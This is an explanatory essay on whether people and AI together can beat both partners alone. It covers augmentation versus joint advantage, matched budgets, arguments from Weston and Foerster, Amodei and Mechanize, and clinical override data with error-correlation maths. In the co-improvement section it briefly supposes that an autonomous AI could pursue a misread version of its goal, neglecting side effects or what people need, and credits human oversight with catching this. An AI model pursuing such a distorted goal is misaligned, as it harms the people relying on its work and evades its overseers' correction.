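# Can people and AI together achieve what neither could alone, and what evidence would show it?

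## What does it mean to reach an outcome that neither could reach alone?

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one result. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a program that marks suspicious areas, or a programmer and a language model take turns writing software. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) describes a common view of the future of work, in which such pairs do better than either the person or the AI would alone. This has become harder to take for granted as AI systems overtake people at more kinds of work, because it isn't obvious what an expert can add when a machine beats even the best experts.

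*Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the American psychologist Licklider (1960), compared the partnership between people and computers to that between a fig tree and a certain insect. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He argued that a computer could take over that work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. He hoped the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought" and process data in ways that no machine of the day approached.

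Licklider expected the symbiosis between people and computers to be temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he conceded the distant future to them. Before then, he expected an interim in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980, which left perhaps 15 years to use the symbiosis, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

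In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute similarly set out to increase a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems, including some "that before seemed insoluble". His example is an architect at a screen who designs a building on a steep hillside while a computer "clerk" does the drawing and arithmetic. Among other things, the clerk calculates that one window will throw sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. According to History of Information's *Douglas Engelbart Issues "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, the report led Licklider, by then at the US defence research agency DARPA, to fund Engelbart's research centre.

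Engelbart measured success against what a person could do without the machine. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a version of the report that appeared a year later, Engelbart (1963) wrote that the combined system would show more intelligence "than an unaided human could demonstrate". That comparison was sensible in 1963 because no computer could design a building by itself. Current AI systems complete many whole tasks unaided, so a comparison now also has to include the machine on its own.

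### Augmentation and joint advantage

Write H for the score of the person alone, AI for the score of the system alone and HAI for the score of the two together, all on the same task. The notation comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments. *Augmentation* means that the person does better with the AI than without it: HAI > H. *Joint advantage* means that the two together do better than the better of the two alone: HAI > max(H, AI). (The literature also calls augmentation "weak synergy", and joint advantage "strong synergy" or "complementarity".) The size of the joint advantage is

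gain = HAI − max(H, AI)

As long as the machine is the weaker partner, the person has the higher solo score, so comparing the team with the person alone is the same as comparing it with the better of the two. Engelbart therefore lost nothing by leaving out the machine's solo score. Once the AI outperforms the person, the two comparisons differ. Someone who only copies the AI's answers will then show augmentation, possibly a lot of it, without contributing anything.

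An experiment with bird photographs shows a positive gain. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, paid online workers to identify birds from ten species, 30 photographs each, with 25 workers assigned to each arm. One arm worked unaided. Another saw an AI's suggestion for every photograph. A third saw the suggestions and also a warning whenever the photograph was of a kind that the AI often got wrong. The "AI" was a mock-up: the experimenters set its answers in advance so that every worker saw 22 right and 8 wrong. As Vaccaro and colleagues report the results, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%, so

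gain = 90 − max(81, 73) = 90 − 81 = 9 percentage points.

The gain was possible because the AI's errors clustered. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary photographs, but it confused similar species and got 3 of 5 wrens and 4 of 5 woodpeckers wrong. A worker who accepted every suggestion on the ordinary photographs, and used their own judgment to get 8 of the ten difficult ones right, would score 27 out of 30, or 90%. The actual workers did something like this. With the AI's help, they beat unaided workers on the ordinary photographs. On the woodpeckers, workers who saw the suggestions without the warnings did worse than people with no AI, and adding the warnings removed that deficit. Only the group that saw the warnings achieved a joint advantage.

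The 9-point gain needs some caution. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement over unaided workers ran from 0 to 16 points. The AI's 73% may also be too low a baseline. A fair *AI-alone baseline* is the best result the AI can reach on the same task without human help, when someone has set it up properly. Here the workers were told about the AI's weak spots, but that information wasn't used to improve the AI's own score. If the AI's mistakes were always swaps between the two species in a pair, as the wording of the warnings suggests, a simple program given the same warnings could swap the answers back and score 26 out of 30, or 87%. The gain would then shrink from 9 points to about 3. Cabrera and colleagues wanted to know whether the warnings helped people, so this isn't a criticism of their study. But a good part of a joint advantage can depend on how much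 effort went into setting up the AI to work alone.

The same experimenters asked other workers to identify fake hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues report scores of 55% for people alone, 73% for the AI alone and 69% for the pair. The pair scored 14 points higher than people alone (the augmentation) and 4 points lower than the AI alone (a gain of −4). On average, the workers would have done better to accept every AI suggestion. The tool helped these workers, but comparing only their scores with and without it would not show that the AI did better alone.

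### The missing arm

Most of the evidence on AI and productivity doesn't include how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect experiments on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. By October 2026 the collection held 1,955 comparisons between assisted and unassisted people, from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Only 171 of the comparisons, about one in eleven, included a score for the AI working alone. The rest can show augmentation, meaning that people do better with AI than without it, but not whether they also do better than the AI alone. For example, a study might find that consultants write better reports with a chatbot, even if the chatbot would write still better ones by itself.

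Researchers often have good reasons to stop there. An employer may only want to know whether a tool helps the staff, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. It just doesn't bear on whether people and AI can do together what neither could do alone. (Where experiments did include the AI alone, both the 2024 and the 2026 analysis found that the average pair fell short of the better partner, a verdict that the researchers behind the Max Planck reanalysis consider too pessimistic for the earlier set.)

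### What "could not" means

"Neither could reach it alone" is a stronger claim than "neither did", and people use it in at least three ways.

People who make this claim may mean that neither partner could reach the result alone, however much time and money it had. It is hard to see how anyone could show this. A mathematical proof, for example, is a finite string of symbols, so a long enough search through all possible strings will eventually find it. And an AI system that has failed a thousand times may succeed on the next attempt, a possibility that no finite experiment can rule out.

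At the other extreme, they may mean only that neither partner reached it *on this occasion*. That is easy to establish but shows very little. Perhaps nobody gave the problem to the AI alone, or somebody gave it one attempt while the pair worked for a month. Stories of joint discovery are usually of this kind, and they can be true without showing what the AI would have done alone in a month.

What an experiment can test is whether either partner could have reached the result *within a given budget*. Fix a total of money, time and computing, allow each arm to spend that much, repeat the comparison over enough problems and see which arm gets furthest. This is a *matched budget*. With B for the budget, the formula becomes

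gain(B) = HAI(B) − max(H(B), AI(B))

and nothing guarantees that the gain has the same sign at every B. Suppose a month of an expert's time costs as much as ten thousand runs of an AI system. If the pair spends the money on the expert, the AI-alone arm is entitled to the ten thousand extra runs, and those may or may not be worth more than the expert. The result can come out either way, and it answers a question that a laboratory with a fixed grant actually has to decide.

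*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes the standard measure of complementarity as a yes-or-no test, which a person and an AI pass if their error together is below the smaller of their two solo errors. Ferrario and colleagues object that this ignores both the size of the gain and the effort, time or training it required, and they ask researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity" instead. They also observe that the measure is only relative, so a person and an AI that both perform very badly alone pass if they do slightly better together than either does alone.

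"Outcome" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a score or an answer. The bird-watching pair reached a score that neither partner reached alone, but it could have done so just by picking the right partner's answer more often, without producing any answer that neither would have given. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish this kind of selection from an exchange of information that can end in an answer neither side first proposed. Experiments mostly measure scores. People who hope joint work will produce new theorems or medicines generally have new answers in mind, and an average score is rather indirect evidence of those.

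The person's role matters too. *Oversight* is limited to checking, approving, rejecting or stopping what the AI produces. In *joint production*, the person supplies content, information or direction that improves the result itself. A worker who corrects the AI's wrong label on a woodpecker takes part in production, while a manager who signs off the finished list of labels oversees it. Licklider drew a similar distinction when he refused to count the "semi-automatic" systems of his day as symbiosis, because people in them mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. Oversight can be very valuable, and it can even raise the score, because rejecting bad results improves the average of those that remain. We therefore need further tests to tell which role the person played in a positive gain.

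### Frontier tasks and superintelligent AI

Identifying ten species of bird is an ordinary task because many people can do it, and so can software. A *frontier task* is at or beyond the limit of what the best experts and the best AI systems can now do, such as a mathematical problem that neither has solved. *Superintelligent AI* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Croxton reported in November that some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027 (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

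Other definitions set the bar higher. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) goes further. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans "even when AI assists them". This definition rules out a joint advantage if the assisting AI is the superintelligent system itself, but leaves the question open if it is a weaker system. The definition based on unaided experts is more useful here because it requires only that AI be greater than H and leaves HAI to be determined by evidence.

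Results on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to frontier tasks, and the error could go in either direction. The 2024 analysis included only experiments with a score for each partner alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out tasks that one or both partners cannot do without the other. On a frontier task both solo scores may be zero, and then any success by the pair is a gain. An average over 30 bird photographs can't be used to estimate how often that would happen. About 85% of the results in the analysis also came from choosing among options that the experimenters had listed, whereas frontier work is largely open-ended and has no answer key. And the people in the bird experiment were online workers, who may have had much less to add to what an AI system already knew than a leading specialist would.

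Across the 2024 analysis, pairs tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner, as in the bird experiment, and to lose when the AI was stronger. If this pattern held for superintelligent AI, which would be stronger than people at nearly everything, the joint advantage would disappear. But that is a large extrapolation from studies such as the one in which online workers overruled a detector of fake hotel reviews, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that findings about earlier AI systems may not hold for newer ones. The prediction also treats each task as a whole, even though a partner who is worse at a task overall may still be better at part of it or know something the other does not.

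## Who says joint work will outdo AI alone, and who disagrees?

People who argue for joint work usually claim more than one thing for it: that it gets further than AI alone, that it is safer, and that it makes for a better future for people. Only the first claim concerns joint advantage, and any of the three can be true without the others. Suppose an AI system working alone finds a new drug in one month, and a group of chemists using the same system needs two. We might still prefer the slower way, because the chemists would notice if the system started to neglect side effects, or because people want to go on doing chemistry. But the chemists would not have made the search more capable.

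Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published in July 2025, is almost entirely about what is better for people. Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a superintelligent assistant that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with a plan he attributes to others in the industry, in which superintelligence automates all valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output". His disagreement with them is about who directs the AI and who benefits. He also says that progress has always come from people pursuing their own aspirations, and that this will matter even more in future. But he gives no reason to think that a scientist with a personal superintelligence would discover more than the superintelligence would alone.

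### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, do make a claim about capability, along with one about safety. They work at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and their subject is AI research itself. Many laboratories are aiming for self-improving AI, which would design and train its own successors with no people involved. Weston and Foerster propose "co-improvement" instead. Researchers and AI would work together on everything from choosing the problem to running the experiments, and each would make the other better at it. Their argument that this would be faster goes roughly like this:

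1. AI is not yet able to do the whole of AI research by itself.
2. People and AI are currently good at quite different things, so they can divide the work well.
3. Some of the big new ideas that the field needs are still missing, and finding such ideas has always taken researchers a lot of effort.
4. AI gets better at a skill when developers train it for that skill, as they did with coding, so they could also train it to be a good research partner.
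5. Therefore, AI built to do research with people will bring superintelligence sooner than an attempt to build AI that improves itself.

Weston and Foerster support the point about big ideas with four past advances that each combined new data with a new method. One combined ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, with AlexNet, the neural network that learned from it. Another combined text from the web with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other two taught models to follow instructions and to reason step by step. All four took many smaller results and dead ends, and they conclude that anything that makes people better at research will speed up the next such advance.

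That seems right, but it only supports augmentation. A researcher with a good AI partner will probably find the next big idea sooner than a researcher without one. The history can't show whether the two will find it sooner than the AI alone, because no AI could do research when AlexNet came out. Weston and Foerster argue that joint work will be faster, but they report no experiments and don't estimate the size of the speed-up.

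The argument also depends on premises that may expire. Weston and Foerster say that AI is not mature enough *yet*, and they expect it to outpace people "in more and more dimensions". In the long run, they think, it will surpass people on every measure by a large margin. They even expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. What they defend is therefore a faster route to that point, and the route stays faster only as long as researchers still have something to add. (How much of AI research the AI systems now do alone is a question for a later section.)

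I think their separate case for safety is stronger, although it too rests on reasoning rather than experiments. People who take part in every step have more chances to notice a wrong direction and change it. A system that has to "solve AI" by itself may pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need. Collaboration could also produce better safety methods. For example, an AI superhuman at machine learning theory might help researchers build provably safe systems.

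None of this requires the researcher to improve the research results. Someone who stops a dangerous training run is providing oversight, and may well slow the work down. The safety argument for joint work could therefore still hold after AI had overtaken people at research, as long as people could still recognise a dangerous direction. The argument that joint work is faster would then hold only if people still had something particular to contribute.

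Weston and Foerster want developers to write benchmarks (standard tests) for research collaboration, and then to create training data and methods that raise the scores. The skills they list cover nearly the whole research cycle:

- identifying problems and creating the benchmarks for them;
- coming up with methods, then designing and running the experiments;
- analysing errors and feeding the lessons back into the next round;
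- developing safety methods, computing infrastructure and practical applications;
- writing up results, and helping groups of people to debate and reach a consensus.

The aim is better research rather than more papers. But Weston and Foerster don't ask for the benchmarks to include the AI's score without the researcher, which seems to me a serious omission. A model that solved the whole problem alone and then explained the solution nicely to its human partner could get an excellent score for collaboration, although the partner contributed nothing. Their term "co-superintelligence" has a similar gap, since it refers to AI helping people reach abilities beyond their present ones. This compares people with AI to people without it, as Engelbart did.

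### Societies of agents and people

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, may come through societies of agents. These are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own and, in the essay's view, can together do more than any single model. People would live and work within these networks and would have to learn to organise and govern them. According to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, the essay says such a network's intelligence lies in the rules, procedures and feedback that connect its members, and that a well-organised group can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter.

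Two of the three essayists had already helped make the argument in March. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) base part of their case on history. They write that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let people build on knowledge they had not worked out themselves, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, but the system worked anyway.

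They see the same thing inside current AI. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others looked at DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models' reasoning resembled a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. By strengthening this pattern, they showed that it partly explains why the models did well on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate, but training that rewards only correct answers makes models more conversational. Evans and colleagues conclude that the way to more powerful AI is to build richer societies, and that these will be "hybrid", with people and AI agents in many shifting combinations.

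I'm not convinced by the step from "societies" to "hybrid". The history and the experiment both suggest that a group can think better than one of its members, but neither shows that the group has to include people. The debate inside DeepSeek-R1 has no human participants. If a thousand AI agents outperform one, then the thousand agents are the proper AI-alone baseline. To show a joint advantage, we would need a society of agents *and people* that does better than the best society of agents. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), another essay for the institute, lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and self-improvement. Progress on coordination could therefore improve the performance of AI alone as much as that of the hybrid.

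Evans and colleagues make people look replaceable when they discuss roles. They write that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, regardless of who occupies them. Neely finds the same view in the DeepMind Institute essay and accepts it for the quality of the output, but rejects it for accountability, because a named person still has to answer for the system. Evans and colleagues' reason for keeping humans in the loop is also political. They argue that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, so people and AI systems have to check each other's power. This may be a very good reason to keep people involved, but it concerns safety and legitimacy rather than whether joint work outdoes AI alone.

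They could have argued that people make a group more capable. On their account, groups think well because the members bring different perspectives, and a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same thing. People might be different enough from the models to catch it, which would make them valuable even if they were weaker on average. But developers can also make agents more varied by combining different models or training them differently, so someone would still have to show that people add a kind of variety that other AI systems don't.

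### How long would the centaur phase last?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called co-improvement "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve" in *Import AI 437*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research. He agrees that the world would be better and saner if people developed future AI cooperatively. But he suspects that Weston and Foerster, faced with the likely imminent automation of AI research, are hoping for a world that is unlikely to exist, and he says their position is perhaps an expression of anxiety.

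Anxious people can be right, so this diagnosis doesn't refute their view, but there is an argument behind it. If AI soon becomes able to do AI research by itself, Weston and Foerster's premise that it can't will be false, possibly before anyone has built the collaborative systems they want. Clark doesn't say why the goal would be hard to achieve. People might have nothing left to add, or competing companies might not wait for them. Only the first reason would count against the claim that joint work is more capable.

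Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI alone to overtake engineers working with AI in software engineering. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* summarises a Business Insider report on a podcast in which he said that engineers and AI together currently outperform either alone, but that this period may be "very brief". He applied the chess term "centaur", which means a human and a computer who play as a single entrant, to programming. He said that 15 to 20 years ago, a human who checked a computer's moves could beat both unaided humans and unaided computers, but that computers alone have since overtaken such teams.

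So Amodei accepts a joint advantage in software now, but doubts that it will last. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to overtake people eventually. Both positions resemble Licklider's prediction of an interim partnership. They differ about how long the interim will last, and so about whether it is worth building AI specially for that period. Five years of joint advantage might justify the effort of developing better research partners, but six months probably wouldn't.

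The chess analogy holds only if software engineering resembles chess in the ways that matter. (A later section covers the chess data.) In chess, the rules and the goal never change and both players can see the whole board, so the human has no information about the position that the computer lacks. A software engineer may know that the customer wants something different from what the specification says, or that a similar design failed three years ago for reasons nobody wrote down. But an AI agent can read the company's messages and question the customer. If that is enough to find out what the engineer knows, the analogy could still hold.

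In the same interview, Amodei warned of disruption to entry-level office jobs within a few years. That could happen even if people working with AI keep outdoing AI alone. If one experienced engineer with AI agents can do what used to take ten engineers, nine jobs may disappear while the remaining engineer still improves the result.

### The case for full automation

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Amodei. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Developers seem to have a choice, they say, between agents that take over entire jobs and tools that only assist the people who do them. They consider this a false choice. Their argument is short:

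1. Agents that fully replace human labour will provide immense benefits that tools for assisting people cannot.
2. If some developers decline to build something so useful, others will build it.
3. Therefore, full automation will come, and developers can only choose whether to hasten it or to wait for others.

A complete replacement might be worth much more than an assistant partly because human participation takes time and costs money. Suppose an AI system can design, run and analyse a small computer experiment in 6 minutes for $1, and a researcher who charges $100 an hour wants to spend an hour discussing each experiment. One joint experiment then takes 66 minutes and costs $101. Working alone, the AI could run 11 experiments in that time, or 101 for that money. The researcher would have to be remarkably insightful to make up for that, and even more so as AI gets faster and cheaper.

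But the researcher doesn't have to discuss every experiment. If they hold a one-hour discussion after every hundred, the experiments and discussion together take 660 minutes and cost $200. AI alone could run 110 experiments in that time, or 200 for that money. To do better than AI alone, the researcher only has to make the hundred experiments worth more than 110 if time is the limit, or more than 200 if money is. That is still hard, but a person who can tell that the whole series is testing the wrong thing might manage it.

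The Effective Altruism Forum post *full automation is a slippery metric* gives an extreme case of this with an imaginary film worker named Hilda, the last human in an otherwise automated industry. She might have a special talent for writing prompts that produce remarkable effects, or for making small changes that improve a script. If she costs very little compared with the films she works on, the studio has no reason to let her go. The cost of human labour can therefore shrink the human share of the work to almost nothing without eliminating it. Hilda is evidence of a joint advantage only if her changes make the films better than the AI could make them with the money spent on her salary. The post also imagines one last person supervising a fleet of driverless cars. That would not strictly be full automation either, but the person's role sounds like oversight rather than joint work.

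Barnett and colleagues predict what developers will build, which is a separate question from whether AI alone can outdo people and AI together. A studio might replace Hilda because the films are nearly as good without her and much easier to produce. Full automation would then win the market even though she and the AI together still made better films. A comparison at equal budgets rightly counts the savings in the AI's favour, but a buyer's willingness to accept a cheaper and slightly worse film doesn't show which arrangement can make the best one.

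Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes that this is inevitable. He argues in a reply for the Cosmos Institute that society can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. His argument, too, is mainly about what gets built, but it has some bearing on capability. If Weston and Foerster are right that AI gets better at collaboration when developers train for it, the score of a human–AI pair depends partly on how much developers have invested in collaboration. If the industry spent everything on autonomous agents, people might add little to them, partly because nobody had designed the agents to use what people know.

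### The premise in dispute

Almost everyone in this debate expects AI to become better than people at most or all intellectual work. Joint work will still outdo AI alone if people have something useful that the AI lacks and cannot cheaply acquire, because some of the budget is then better spent on involving a person than on running more AI. Otherwise, the whole budget should go to the AI.

Whether an AI system needs a person's knowledge depends partly on how cheaply it could get the same knowledge another way. Suppose a chemist remembers that a certain reaction failed in an unpublished experiment, and an AI system planning a new drug lacks this information. If the only other way to find out is $50,000 of laboratory work, an hour of the chemist's time is well worth paying for. If the system can predict the failure with a $10 simulation, it doesn't need the chemist for this.

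Once the chemist has written the failure down, that knowledge is available to every later AI system. For joint work to keep its advantage, people would have to keep gaining knowledge that the AI lacks, for example from new work at the bench, or have some ability they can't pass on. This is a slight difficulty for Weston and Foerster, because the training data they want for collaborative AI would presumably record what good researchers contribute, and a model might learn from those records to make the contributions itself.

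Weston and Foerster say that people and AI have complementary skills now, but they don't name a research skill that AI will be unable to learn. For Amodei's forecast to come true, AI must soon learn to do whatever engineers still contribute. For Barnett and colleagues to be right, the same must happen across the whole economy. None of them measures how much skill or knowledge people still have that AI lacks, or how hard it would be for an AI system to get it from a source other than people.

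Knowledge of what people want may be the best candidate in these writings for something a person could add to an AI's work. Weston and Foerster worry that an autonomous system would misunderstand its goal. They present this as a danger, but it can also simply produce bad work. A house that nobody wants to live in is a bad design, however clever the engineering. People have an obvious claim to know their own wishes better than an AI does. But telling the AI what to design at the start would not give the pair an advantage, because a fair test gives the AI working alone the same instructions. The person would have to add something later, perhaps after seeing a draft and realising that they had asked for the wrong thing, and the AI would have to be unable to predict that reaction with less effort than asking would take.

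## When can a weaker judge improve on a stronger one?

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each decide whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the AI is right more often. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The doctor can improve on the AI's answers by overruling it when it is wrong and deferring to it when it is right. This is possible even though the doctor is less accurate on average, but the lower accuracy makes it harder, and we can calculate by how much.

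### Eight patterns of right and wrong

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses decisions in which a person gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. The two answers and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table shows how often each pattern occurred when orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays and when radiologists classified knee injuries from MRI scans.

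| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Spinal X-ray | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 4 | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 10 | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 9 | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | 38 | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 5 | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | 45 | 202 |
| right | right | wrong | 16 | 11 |
| right | right | right | 161 | 947 |

*Human correction* means that when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong. The orthopaedists met this condition, with 45 right overrides and 9 wrong ones, but the radiologists did not, with 202 right and 238 wrong. *Algorithmic correction* means that when the final decision follows the AI against the person's first answer, the AI is right more often than wrong. Both groups met this condition. The orthopaedists made 38 right switches to the AI's answer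 and 5 wrong ones, and the radiologists made 46 right and 21 wrong.

Now suppose that the final decision always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Campagner and colleagues prove that there is then a joint advantage exactly when both kinds of correction hold. The proof is short. The final decisions differ from the AI's answers only where the person overrode the AI, and they differ from the person's first answers only where the person switched to the AI's. Counting correct answers,

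final − AI = right overrides − wrong overrides

final − person = right switches − wrong switches

Both differences are positive exactly when both kinds of correction hold. If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because a final decision more accurate than the AI's is then also more accurate than the person's.

The theorem is nearly true by definition, because "human correction" just means overrides that do more good than harm. It doesn't explain what makes overrides helpful on balance, but it does show that we should look for the explanation in how people handle disagreements.

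The orthopaedists didn't quite satisfy the assumption about agreement. They reversed 26 of the 191 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, 10 times rightly and 16 times wrongly. A more general version of the theorem subtracts this net loss of 6 from both differences. Out of 288 answers, the final decisions had 45 − 9 − 6 = 30 more correct than the AI and 38 − 5 − 6 = 27 more than the orthopaedists' first attempts. The orthopaedists first scored 79%, the AI 78% and the final decisions 88%. For the knee scans, the same comparison with the AI gives 202 − 238 − 10 = −46, out of 1,548. The final decisions reached 77%, slightly better than the radiologists' first answers (76%) but worse than the AI (80%).

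### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues made the same count for five more studies, four on endoscopy and one on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heartbeat.

| Study | Person | AI | Final | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
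| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but joint advantage appeared only in the first three, where human correction held as well. In those three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, if only just in the X-ray study. In the other four the AI was more accurate. (The average results across experiments follow the same pattern.)

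Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. Their counts seem to point to a different problem, because the clinicians usually overrode the AI when it disagreed with them. The radiologists kept their first answer in 440 of the 507 cases of disagreement, and in each of the four failures the clinicians did so more than two thirds of the time. But the radiologists were poor at telling good overrides from bad ones. They kept 91% of their answers when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 84% when they were wrong and the AI was right. For the orthopaedists, the figures were 90% and 19%.

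These studies are weak evidence about strong AI. Five of the seven, including all four that found no joint advantage, used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. The two that used a real AI both found a joint advantage, but in both the AI was the less accurate partner. The 288 X-ray decisions covered only 12 images. Clinicians always made the final decision on a second look, which may have helped a little even without advice.

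### The odds against the weaker judge

How good does a person have to be at spotting the AI's mistakes? Write a for the AI's accuracy and h for the person's, and suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that a case that is hard for one is no harder than usual for the other. The AI is right and the person wrong in a share a(1 − h) of all cases. The person is right and the AI wrong in a share h(1 − a). So for each disagreement in which the person is right, the number in which the AI is right is

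a(1 − h) / h(1 − a)

If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the odds when they disagree are 0.19 / 0.04, or 4.75 to 1, in the AI's favour. With an AI that is right 99.5% of the time, the odds are 0.199 / 0.004, or about 50 to 1.

The doctor should therefore defer to the AI in a disagreement unless there is some further sign that the AI is wrong, and that sign has to be strong enough to outweigh the odds that the AI is right. Its strength is how much more often the doctor overrides the AI when the doctor is right than when the AI is right. The orthopaedists overrode the AI in 90% of the disagreements where they were right and 19% of those where it was right, a ratio of 4.7. This was far more than they needed, since the AI was right in only 47 of their 97 disagreements. For the radiologists the ratio was about 1.1, and the odds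 against them were 284 to 223, or about 1.3 to 1, so they needed only slightly better judgment about when to override the AI. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would need a ratio of 4.75 against an AI that is right 95% of the time, which is slightly higher than the orthopaedists' ratio.

Now suppose the doctor has a better signal, and overrides the AI in 90% of the disagreements where the doctor is right but only 10% of those where the AI is right. In 1,000 cases with the 95% AI, the doctor is right in 40 disagreements and the AI in 190. The doctor corrects 36 wrong answers and overturns 19 right ones, which raises accuracy from 95% to 96.7%. With the 99.5% AI, the doctor is right in 4 disagreements and the AI in 199. The doctor then corrects only 3 or 4 wrong answers and overturns about 20 right ones, so accuracy falls from 99.5% to 97.9%. Whether the doctor improves the results therefore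 depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the doctor's skill at spotting mistakes.

In both cases the doctor knows the right answer to 80% of the questions the AI gets wrong. Perfect selection would therefore remove 80% of the AI's errors, whether there are 50 of them or 5. But the errors are harder to find when there are only 5. To improve on the better AI, the doctor would have to override it in fewer than 2% of the disagreements in which it is right.

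Some signals are that strong. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer can correct the formula without being good at predicting cinema visits in general. Campagner and colleagues use the term "broken leg" for cases like this, in which a person correctly sees that the AI is wrong. Such private information can outweigh odds of 50 to 1, but a general feeling that the AI's answer looks strange probably can't.

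### When both make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a generous assumption, since a blurred X-ray is hard for everyone. *Error correlation* measures how far the person and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Writing r for the correlation, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

(1 − h)(1 − a) + r √[h(1 − h) a(1 − a)]

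For the 80% doctor and the 95% AI, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the number of shared errors from 10 to 36 in 1,000 cases. That leaves only 14 cases in which the doctor could correct the AI, and the odds that the AI is right when they disagree rise from 4.75 to 1 to nearly 12 to 1. At a correlation of about 0.46, the highest possible with these accuracies, the doctor is wrong every time the AI is, so siding with the doctor never corrects an error.

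Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, look for a limit on what any rule can achieve by using two partners' confidence to combine their answers into one. In their model, no such rule can produce a joint advantage unless the error correlation is below a threshold. For two equally accurate partners who do little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy, about 0.5. With K possible answers, it shrinks by a factor of √(K − 1). Their explanation for the limit is that when errors are highly correlated, the partners disagree mostly when both are unsure.

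The test covered 4,000 pairs, each made up of a person and an image-recognition model that both sorted photographs into 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2% over their better member, while those above it gained 0.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

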